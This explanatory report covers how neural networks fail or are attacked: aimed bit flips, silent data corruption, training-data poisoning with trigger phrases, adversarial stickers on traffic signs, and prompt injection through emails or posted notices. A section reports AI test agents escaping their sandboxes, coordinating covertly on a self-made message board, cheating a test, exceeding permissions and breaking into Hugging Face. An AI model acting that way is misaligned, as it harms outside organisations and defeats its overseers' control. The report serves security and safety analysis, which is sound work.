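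In the six smaller networks that Abumandour and colleagues studied, the 8-bit weights made up between 90.3 and 99.8 percent of all the bits. At 99.8 percent, about one in 500 random flips hits one of the precise numbers. An attacker can aim at those numbers every time, whereas 64 random flips have only a 12 percent chance of hitting at least one (1 − 0.998^64 ≈ 0.12).

Their measurements fit this explanation. Across the six smaller networks and four language models, up to 64 random flips left the median accuracy almost unchanged in most cases. Aimed flips in the ordinary memory of a real server brought all ten to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. Four of them show the range:

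| Network and task | Before | After aimed flips | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, images | 95.9% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50, images | 96.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| DS-CNN, spoken commands | 92.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, multiple-choice questions | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

A random flip can still hit a dangerous bit. *Rotated Robustness* describes 500 trials with random flips in a small language model. In 26 trials (5.2 percent), the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. The 5.2 percent figure does not estimate how often accidents ruin a model in practice, because each trial flipped about 300 bits in every million. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rates of 1 to 10 wrong bits in a million for hardware exposed to radiation, and 1 to 10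 in a trillion for data-centre memory with error correction.

### Accidents in real machines

Hardware can also corrupt a network without radiation or an attacker. In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent data corruption.

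Ma and colleagues got access to 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests for this problem. They trained the same language model further on each of them and on a healthy machine. On CosmosQA, a set of reading questions, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.79 percent. Most of the models from the faulty machines scored close to this, but one scored 0 percent.

The same machine gave nearly normal results on two other sets of questions, so a faulty machine doesn't always ruin a model. On CosmosQA, the model's training error jumped close to the end of the run, leaving little time to recover. Models on other machines had similar jumps earlier and did recover. The damage therefore depended on timing. Here the timing was bad luck, but an attacker with access to the machine might be able to choose it.

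In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted calculations while training two small language models. Corrupting some parts of the models caused large jumps in the training error that faded as training went on. Corrupting the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to caused only small jumps but left the largest lasting changes. An engineer who watched for sudden jumps could easily miss these errors.

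Repeating a calculation is one way to stop such an error. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, built a detector for suspicious updates and repeated the latest training step whenever it flagged one. This worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. The method assumes that the second calculation will be right, which is reasonable for a temporary hardware fault but less reasonable for an attack, because someone who can corrupt a calculation once may be able to do it again.

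### Wrong labels by accident and on purpose

Suppose a photograph in the training data shows a road worker in reflective clothing but is labelled "no pedestrian". A tired labeller may have pressed the wrong key, or someone may have mislabelled it deliberately so that cars would ignore road workers. Training changes the weights in the same way in either case.

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. In the 2004 scheme, it would be a malicious development fault, the class that includes Trojan horses and logic bombs. Like a logic bomb, a poisoned network can behave normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a certain phrase in a prompt or pattern on a jacket.

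Neural networks can tolerate many random labelling errors in their training data. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network trained with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one still recognised more than 90 percent of handwritten test digits. Random errors don't consistently favour any one wrong answer, so they largely cancel out and the network can still learn from the correct labels.

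Poisoned training examples all push a model toward the same behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest model's training data, the poisoned text made up about 0.00016 percent of the total.

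The two experiments use different tasks and measure different outcomes, so they don't show how much more damaging a poisoned example is than a mistaken one. Users would notice gibberish, and teaching a model something subtler and more dangerous might take more documents. But a developer who knows only that 99.9 percent of the training data are sound can't conclude that the model is safe from poisoning.

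Accidental mistakes can also be systematic. If the labelling instructions don't mention people in wheelchairs, hundreds of labellers may leave them unlabelled, and the detector may learn to ignore them. The damage then resembles that of a targeted attack, although nobody intended it.

### From a wrong answer to an injury

Many errors never lead to a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the system may never use the part of its state that is wrong, or may overwrite it in time. Unplanned redundancy can also keep an error from causing a failure, and the networks that kept working after 100,000 random sign flips seem to have had a lot of it.

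Designers plan protections against other errors. Error correction on workstation GPUs can repair one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detect two, but three can get through unnoticed. NVIDIA recommends error correction against attacks like GPUHammer, which flipped one bit at a time. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused far more flips, including 387 double flips and two triple flips on four GPUs without error correction.

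With error correction on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour, because the hardware shuts down when it finds an error it can't repair. Recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. Error correction prevented much of the corruption but made the system less available. That trade-off is good for a factory cart that can stop where it is, but dangerous for a car on a motorway. Some corruption still got through, partly because programs could keep using the wrong data for about 10 milliseconds before the shutdown.

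A check that detects only crashes will miss a system that keeps running but gives wrong answers. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put a small computer running an image classifier in a proton beam to learn how such hardware might behave in space. In one series of 100 images, it classified the first 61 correctly and then answered "bird" for the remaining 39, although none of the test images showed a bird. It kept answering on time, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings all looked normal. The researchers couldn't tell which component the beam had disturbed, so flipped weights may not have been the cause. On seven other occasions the system stopped working, which a simple monitor would have detected.

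In another proton test, silent errors in Google's AI chips were two to three times as frequent as memory errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports one silent error for every 14.4 to 20 rad of radiation on average, depending on the program. The uncorrectable memory errors, which halted the test, occurred about once every 44 rad.

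Even a person who reads a language model's answer may not notice the fault. Wen and colleagues flipped random bits in several models that solved mathematical problems or wrote code. At high error rates the models produced gibberish, but at low rates most of the faulty answers were fluent and contained bad reasoning. Some of these may have been mistakes the models would have made anyway. At the lowest rate in the study, one bit in a trillion, a model with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights would usually have no flipped bits. Still, damage is clearly harder to spot when the answers remain fluent.

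Whether an error in a car's pedestrian detector leads to an injury depends on whether the detector misses a person or reports one who isn't there. SMIRK double-checks its detector only when the detector reports a pedestrian, so if an attacker made it miss people, only the driver could still prevent an injury.

None of these experiments on memory or training data involved a moving vehicle, so they provide no direct evidence for the last step, from a wrong answer to an injury. That evidence comes from failures that involved no attack, such as those of the two cars that hit the dummy in most of the IIHS night-time runs. Failing to brake has the same physical result whatever the cause, so these collisions also show what could happen if an attacker disabled the detection.

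Some security breaches don't change how the network behaves. If a thief copies footage from a car's cameras, the people in the footage lose some privacy, but the car brakes as well as before. Avižienis and colleagues grade the severity of such failures by the type of information disclosed. In rare cases, the consequences could still be catastrophic, for instance if the footage reveals the address of someone in hiding. The harm would come from what a person does with the information, without any error by the network.

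### What a stolen model is good for

Copying the weights of a car's detector doesn't affect the car's braking, but it can make a later attack easier. The thief can use the copy to look for hostile inputs or damaging changes, as often as necessary and without anyone noticing, and attack the real system only after finding one that works.

According to Abumandour and colleagues, most earlier methods of attacking a model's weights need the exact weights and some test data to work out which bits to flip. Keeping the weights confidential therefore also helps to protect their integrity. If the owner keeps training the model after the weights are stolen, the bits that would have done the most damage to the old version may no longer be the most damaging in the new one.

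Abumandour and colleagues' method weakens this protection because the attacker needs to know only the network's structure, not its weights or any data, and can use a flip in any of the precise numbers. In simulated memory where only one bit in 100 million could flip, the method reduced networks to guessing in up to 84 percent of runs. Three earlier methods never did so under the same conditions, although two used the full weights and the third used 90 percent of the weight bits. Secrecy still helps if the structure isn't public, but many companies build on published designs, so an attacker has little left to steal.

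A single breach can also lead to both theft and tampering. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that lets a program read or change another program's data on the same GPU, including a model's weights. An owner who finds that someone has copied a model this way also has to check whether the original has been changed.

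## Hostile inputs, in the laboratory and in use

An attacker who can't reach a network's weights or training data may still be able to control its inputs. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19 percent of it, and photographed it from four distances. Four research networks read the sign correctly from the photographs in only 6 of 16 cases. Versions trained with the paper's defence got 12 right.

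The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model answers wrongly. Serban and colleagues give the usual mathematical form. If a network *f* gives an image *x* its correct label *l*, the attacker looks for a new image *x*′ that

minimises ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ while *f*(*x*′) = *l*′, where *l*′ ≠ *l*

The double bars stand for the distance between the two images. This distance can be the number of changed pixels, the largest change to any one pixel, or the ordinary geometric distance, which combines all the changes.

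The distance can be very small because the attacker aims each change. Suppose a unit in the network adds up 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by 0.02, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the pixels with positive weights by 0.02 and lower the others by the same amount. Every change then raises the total, which shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, a hundred times as much as with random noise. Real networks are more complicated, but the contrast resembles the one between aimed and random bit flips.

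Serban and colleagues give two reasons why adversarial examples matter. An attacker might exploit them, and they suggest that networks are fragile even without an attacker. But an input the network gets wrong, even if it is close to one it gets right, may not be one that rain or a worn camera would ever produce. In the example above, random noise hardly changes the total. Developers who want to know how often ordinary disturbances cause failures have to test those disturbances, as IIHS did with reflective clothing.

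### From the sign to the brakes

Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a driverless car's detector doesn't recognise it. The car runs the sign only if the error survives several stages:

| Stage | What happens | In dependability terms | What could end the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Stickers change its appearance | a malicious external fault | Someone removes the stickers |
| Camera | The pattern enters the image | the fault reaches the system | Blur, glare or distance destroys the pattern |
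| Detector | The weights respond to the pattern, and the score for "stop sign" falls too low | a vulnerability, then an error | The next image gives a high score |
| Label | The detector reports no stop sign | failure of the detector, and an external fault for the planner | The planner remembers the sign or has it on a map |
| Planner | It plans to drive on and sends no brake command | an error, then failure of the planner | Another sensor detects crossing traffic |
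| Brakes | They work perfectly but receive no command | failure of the car | A driver brakes |

Even if the car drives through, nobody gets hurt if the junction is empty.

A network's errors don't always change what the car does. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wore T-shirts printed with patterns that a car's network often mistook for stop signs, yet in several cases the car didn't stop. The paper does not establish why, but one possible reason is that planners wait for more evidence. The test car in *RACF* (2026) brakes for a stop sign only after several detections and an estimate of the distance. An attack on such a car can succeed just by delaying the braking, and *RACF* counts late braking as a failure even if the car eventually stops.

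Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, found that an attack's success can depend on the range at which it works. They designed pictures that a detector classifies as a stop sign but most people don't. In ten simulated runs, their picture made the car stop every time, while three earlier designs never did. The detector recognised the earlier designs only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. In a comparison outside the simulator, one of the earlier designs worked from about 15 metres and the new picture from 30.

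This is also a reason to be cautious about the 35 mph sign. The researchers took their most distant photograph from 4.58 metres, which a car at that speed covers in 0.3 seconds. A moving car should have read the sign long before then, so a misreading at that distance is weak evidence of how the car would behave.

### Would an attacker bother?

Anyone who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, used this example to argue that much of the research on adversarial examples had little to do with security. Knocking a sign down requires no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and against any detector. Wind also knocks signs down, so cars have to cope with missing signs even without attackers.

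Gilmer and colleagues criticized more than fifty papers about defending networks against very small changes to an image. These papers mostly assume that the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. A real attacker can usually choose the image and alter it as much as necessary. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need changes that nobody could see, and didn't find a compelling one. They also doubted that a stop sign detector would be better if it resisted tiny changes but missed ordinary stop signs more often.

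Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, largely agree. They think papers sometimes exaggerate the security consequences, and they ask why an attacker should keep changes small if the machine can't distinguish a small change from a large one and usually no human is watching. They add that a description of an attacker's aims and abilities is hypothetical and may not match any real attacker.

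None of them denied that hostile inputs exist. The disagreement is about which attacks are realistic enough to justify a defence. Gilmer and colleagues describe spammers who build images from scratch to get past filters, and people who crop or re-film pay-per-view boxing matches so that software won't recognise the stolen stream. These attackers have a clear motive, and their changes are often large and obvious.

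Defenders of the stop-sign research can reply that a bag over a sign works only until someone removes it. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a subtle attack may last longer and be easier to deny. It could also target only automated cars, because human drivers would still read the sign correctly. Ma and colleagues make a similar case for their disguised signs, which an attacker could print on a billboard or a T-shirt without touching a real sign. When they showed pictures to 121 people, 90 percent saw a real sign in a picture of an ordinary one, but only 21 percent saw one in the disguised version.

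The disguise isn't perfect, though, since only 41 percent thought the disguised picture was likely to appear in daily life. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shops already sell shirts with ordinary road signs on them. An attacker who doesn't mind people recognising the sign could wear one of those instead. In early trials for *RACF*, an attack's success depended mainly on how much of the stop sign the patch covered, which suggests that a plain piece of cardboard might work nearly as well. An adversarial design is therefore useful mainly to an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed.

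The dispute hardly affects the argument from fragility. Gilmer and colleagues themselves cite work by Rosenfeld in which moving one object around in the background sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects. Such natural changes can happen without an attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues recommend more research on them.

### What happened in commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. A single success doesn't show how many cars are vulnerable, so Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent models from best-selling brands in the United States. They presented their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

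The researchers reproduced three published methods of making stickers that hide a sign. Carmakers keep their networks secret, so the researchers designed the stickers on two research networks and relied on the attacks also working on the cars. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. These five pairs of car and sign, with three methods and two research networks, gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the empty roof of a car park in sunshine. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when it should have.

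The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations with stickers, two worked every time, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks on unfamiliar networks.

Three runs per combination are few, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But 84 failures in 84 runs across the 28 combinations make it unlikely that many of these attacks work often under these conditions. The results could differ at road speeds, because a car covers the last 50 metres to a sign in about 3 seconds at 35 mph, compared with about 22 seconds at 5 mph, and so has fewer chances to recognise the sign.

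Wang and colleagues think one reason for the low success rate is that many cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present.

This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has five chances to recognise a sign, and an attack has an independent 50 percent chance of working each time. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. To fake a sign, it has to work only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. In tests on six research networks, one published method of hiding signs had looked more effective than its counterpart for faking them. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the hiding method had a success rate of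 12.4 percent and the faking method 64.2 percent.

But memory can't fully explain the car park results. The one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled had it.

Ma and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, then tested fake signs on two commercial cars. In 97 percent of the runs, the dashboard or central screen showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign that didn't exist. This fits the idea that faking a sign is easier than hiding one, although the method was also new and the cars may have been different from those in the earlier study.

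In both studies the researchers judged success by what the car displayed. A driver can ignore a false speed limit on a screen, but a car that obeyed it on a motorway might slow down suddenly in front of other traffic. Ma and colleagues demonstrated needless stops only in simulation. The tests are good evidence that a stranger can make some commercial cars misread the road, but they involved no reported accidents.

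### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Language models can also receive hostile inputs, which can be plain words. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model may then follow them as if they came from its user.

This is possible because an agent's harness joins the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one long text. The harness can label the parts, but the same weights process all of them. The model learns in training to treat some parts as orders and others as information, and no separate mechanism inside it enforces the difference.

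Suppose a company's agent summarises incoming emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address. The instruction is an external fault, and the model's tendency to obey such text is the vulnerability. If the agent adds the forwarding to its plan, that is an error, which becomes a failure when the agent sends the list. The error does not become a failure if the agent has no permission to send emails, or if a person has to approve each one.

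The objection that attackers have easier options has less force here. Physical sabotage won't get a stranger a company's customer list, but emailing an instruction to the company's agent is easy. The instruction doesn't have to be subtle, as long as nobody reads the email before the agent does.

Robots that use language models face the same problem if they can read text in their camera images. Someone could post a notice on a warehouse wall telling a robot to put its load down in front of a fire exit. The danger depends on what the robot can do without permission, much as the danger from a bad label depends on the planner and the brakes.

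An attacker can also redirect a vehicle with images instead of words. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that altered images led a simulated car to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 route pairs. The attack also worked on a physical test platform. A car hijacked this way may drive smoothly and obey traffic rules throughout, so a monitor that checks only for crashes or erratic driving would miss the attack.

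### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) without internet access, but the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used this service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

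- On May 12, during training, an agent left the first known message.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about activity that staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't have to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but by July 8 the agents had created a new board.
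- From July 10 to 12, agents found Hugging Face login credentials that were publicly exposed, exploited previously unknown flaws, and ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers.
- On July 16, Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It made the connection the next day and announced it on July 21.

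OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the main model was a research prototype the company never intended to release. It ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and the monitors that normally read the models' written reasoning weren't running during these tests.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of the agents' behaviour from July 7 to 13 by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flags. But they believed that the scoring program would reject a flag obtained by cheating, and the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to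 learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program contained no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their results.

Text from other agents also changed what some agents did, much as a prompt injection would. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and stopped. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no authority to give it. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, one because the activity was "clearly unethical".

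Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI, according to the report's opening, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt notes that the extent of the security breach was outside their remit, so the evidence about the damage comes mainly from the two companies.

The damage the two companies recorded was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. OpenAI adds that its agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset and took control of an application owned by a customer of Modal, another cloud company.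 They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Neither company reports any physical harm.

The agents controlled servers in several parts of a platform where people download models. An intruder in that position might be able to alter a model that someone later installs in a safety-critical system. Nobody has shown that these agents tried to do this, or that their access would have been enough.

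### Was it an attack?

The chain of fault, error and failure describes the incident well, but the description depends on whose system one examines:

| | OpenAI's test | Hugging Face's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | flaws in the isolation, missing monitors, and training that may have rewarded cheating | a hostile dataset, which met flaws in the software that processes datasets |
| Error | agents plan to break into other systems | the intruder's code runs on a server |
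| Failure | agents leave the sandbox and enter other companies' systems | private data and credentials reach an outsider |

The failure in the middle column is also the external fault in the right-hand column. Avižienis and colleagues' definition of confidentiality applies too, whatever the agents' reasons, because nobody had authorised them to read Hugging Face's data.

The 2004 scheme counts an attack as a malicious fault, and malicious faults come from people who mean harm. OpenAI says that "no human directed" the agents' actions. Its staff had told the agents to hack, but only the programs in the test. Their decision to run the test with fewer safeguards looks more like one of the scheme's deliberate, non-malicious faults, a choice that turned out badly. So if a malicious fault requires a person with a harmful purpose, the intrusion at Hugging Face was not an attack. That result is odd,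 because Hugging Face had reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to the police.

One could drop the requirement that the purpose be human. The agents pursued a goal, and some went ahead after writing that their actions were probably unauthorised. They don't seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face, but a student who breaks into a school office to see the marking scheme doesn't want to hurt the school either, and most people would still call that a break-in. This reading requires only that the agents' behaviour was organised around a goal, not that they have feelings or a conscience. But it makes classification depend on interpreting an agent's written reasoning, which a victim usually can't see.

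Defenders may find it more useful to ask whether the source of a fault looks for weaknesses without permission and adapts when blocked. A cosmic ray does neither, and a company's own security testers look for weaknesses with permission. The agents had no permission, and they built a new message board within days of losing the old one. By this test, Hugging Face faced an attacker, and estimates based on random faults would have been far too optimistic.

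The agents' purpose still matters for preventing a repeat. The threat of prosecution may deter a human intruder, but it is unlikely to deter an agent trying to pass a test. OpenAI's remedies include stronger isolation, monitoring, and training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

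A user's purpose is also hard to recognise from an input alone. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the intruder's commands, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use an openly available model on its own computers instead. By the time it announced the break-in, it had closed the vulnerable paths and replaced the stolen credentials, although it still didn't know who or what had used them.

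## How much testing justifies trust, and what an attacker changes

Suppose the makers of a braking system claim that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. They test it on 100 pedestrians and it detects them all. This is weak evidence, because even a system that missed one in 100 would pass such a test 37 percent of the time. To support their claim, the makers need about 3,000 tests without a miss.

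### Where the number comes from

If a system fails on a random demand (an occasion on which it has to respond) with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The makers want a system that fails this often to pass at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, the exact number of tests is 2,995. Systems that fail more often than *p* are even less likely to pass every test, so passing without a failure supports, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below *p*.

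Passing a test at 95 percent confidence does not mean that the system has a 95 percent probability of being good enough. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that the two ideas have "radically different meanings". Suppose that 10 of 1,000 detectors never fail and the other 990 fail on average once in 1,000 demands. After 3,000 tests each, all 10 good detectors will have passed without a failure, but so will about 49 of the others. Most of the detectors that passed are therefore bad, although each passed a test at 95 percent confidence.

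Bloomfield and Rushby write that the number of tests needed becomes "astronomical" if any of them fail. The increase is modest in this calculation, where a plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 tests. But engineers who find a failure in safety-critical software normally repair it, and the repaired version has no test record.

The tests also have to be random draws from the operational profile, and someone has to judge each result correctly. SMIRK's camera takes 3,000 images in five minutes, but these aren't all independent tests. If they show 30 pedestrians in 100 images each, and the detector recognises each pedestrian in either all 100 images or none, the makers have run 30 tests, which support only a claim of "below one in 10". *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring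 even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

### A billion hours

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the combined operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which leads to a target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

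They then ask what a clean test record can predict. Without other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without failure has about an even chance of running another *n* without failure. (If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), just over one half.) Establishing an even chance of a billion hours without failure would take about a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century. The 3/*p* rule requires three times as much testing for 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours.

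Driverless cars face a similar problem. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, so the rule requires some 300 million miles without a death to show that a driverless car is no worse. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives 275 million, because the actual death rate is slightly higher. The study of Waymo's crash record covered about 50 million miles. That is enough to estimate a crash rate, since it implies about 64 crashes, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would cause only about half a death on average over that distance. The public may also demand that driverless cars be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby think the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times safer, which would multiply the required miles by the same factor.

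Aircraft nevertheless get approval, and their safety record is very good. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators ask manufacturers to follow demanding development practices, rather than to prove statistically that their software has few design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of excellent production and independent checks that include statistical testing. The confidence comes largely from engineers' understanding of why the design should work. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that level of understanding infeasible for neural networks at present.

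### Adding what people already know

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference lets them start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it as results come in. But nobody can justify every detail of a full prior, and when tests produce few or no failures, the unjustified details can strongly affect the result.

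Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for less. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most ε". Of all the priors that fit this statement, CBI uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion. If the assessors want to claim that the failure rate is at most *p*, where *p* is larger than ε, the worst case is simple. Every good system fails at exactly ε, and every other system fails only just more often than *p*, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. With prior confidence θ and *n* demands without a failure, the assessors can then claim a confidence of at least:

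θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Bishop and colleagues apply this to cars. Their assessor starts out 90 percent confident that a car is 100 times safer than the average human driver, and wants 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe. The odds have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.11. With *p* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this takes ln 2.11 / (*p* − ε), or about 69 million miles without a death. Without the prior, the test would need more than 200 million additional miles, so the prior needs to be sound.

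Bloomfield and Rushby describe an even larger saving. If assessors are 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing, they can conclude that it will probably run for another 10*n*. How probable this is depends on *y*, the chance that a faulty system would survive the first *n* hours:

(0.95 + 0.05*y*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*y*)

With the least favourable value of *y*, the assessors' confidence after testing is about 96 percent. Almost all of it comes from the prior. They could have claimed 95 percent before any testing, because they were already that confident that the system had no faults, and a system without faults never fails. If they had started at 50 percent, the same tests would have guaranteed only about 60 percent.

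Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt can matter. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but 10 percent turn out much worse, with one in 100. A passenger on a new model accepts a risk of up to

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or one in 1,000. Making the good models ten times safer would hardly change this figure, while halving the number of bad ones would halve it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where the assessment before operation was badly wrong, and argue that risk figures should include this possibility.

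For neural networks, the difficulty is finding a defensible prior. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) divide a network's error rate into a part that is unavoidable because some images have no clear right answer, a part due to a poor choice of network structure, and a part due to imperfect training. They suggest, as an initial idea, that careful work at each stage of development could justify some confidence that the two avoidable parts are zero. Good practice can reduce these errors, but it is hard to say whether it justifies 50 or 95 percent confidence that they are zero.

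Under CBI, a single failure can also sharply reduce the confidence that assessors can justify. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If assessors assume only that its total failure rate can't be below some tiny value, one false alarm cuts the confidence they can justify to zero, no matter how many correct decisions come before or after it. This happens because they haven't ruled out that a sufficiently reliable monitor would fail only by missing dangers, in which case a false alarm proves that this monitor isn't reliable enough. If they can also defend a minimum rate for each kind of failure, even one in 10¹⁵, a finite number of successes is enough to restore their confidence.

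Assessors who know that a failure occurred, but not which kind, avoid this collapse and end up more confident because they lack that detail. Salako and Muhammad conclude that records that omit the kind of failure can make an assessment dangerously optimistic, even when the assessors try to be cautious. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) had already called CBI's caution relative, because the most pessimistic prior for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another.

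### Bootstrapping a fleet

A manufacturer can deploy a system before it has assurance for a billion hours of operation and build that assurance in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. In their example, a new system has few copies in its first year, which operate for perhaps 100,000 hours in total. With a strong prior and CBI's tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of tests are enough to support that year of operation. If nothing goes wrong, the year's experience supports a larger fleet in the next. Four more tenfold steps lead from 100,000 hours to a billion.

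Bishop and colleagues describe the same idea as a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation over which the risk of an accident stays below an agreed limit. Safe operation extends the horizon, but a growing fleet reaches it sooner. A regulator could therefore control the risk by limiting how quickly the manufacturer adds vehicles.

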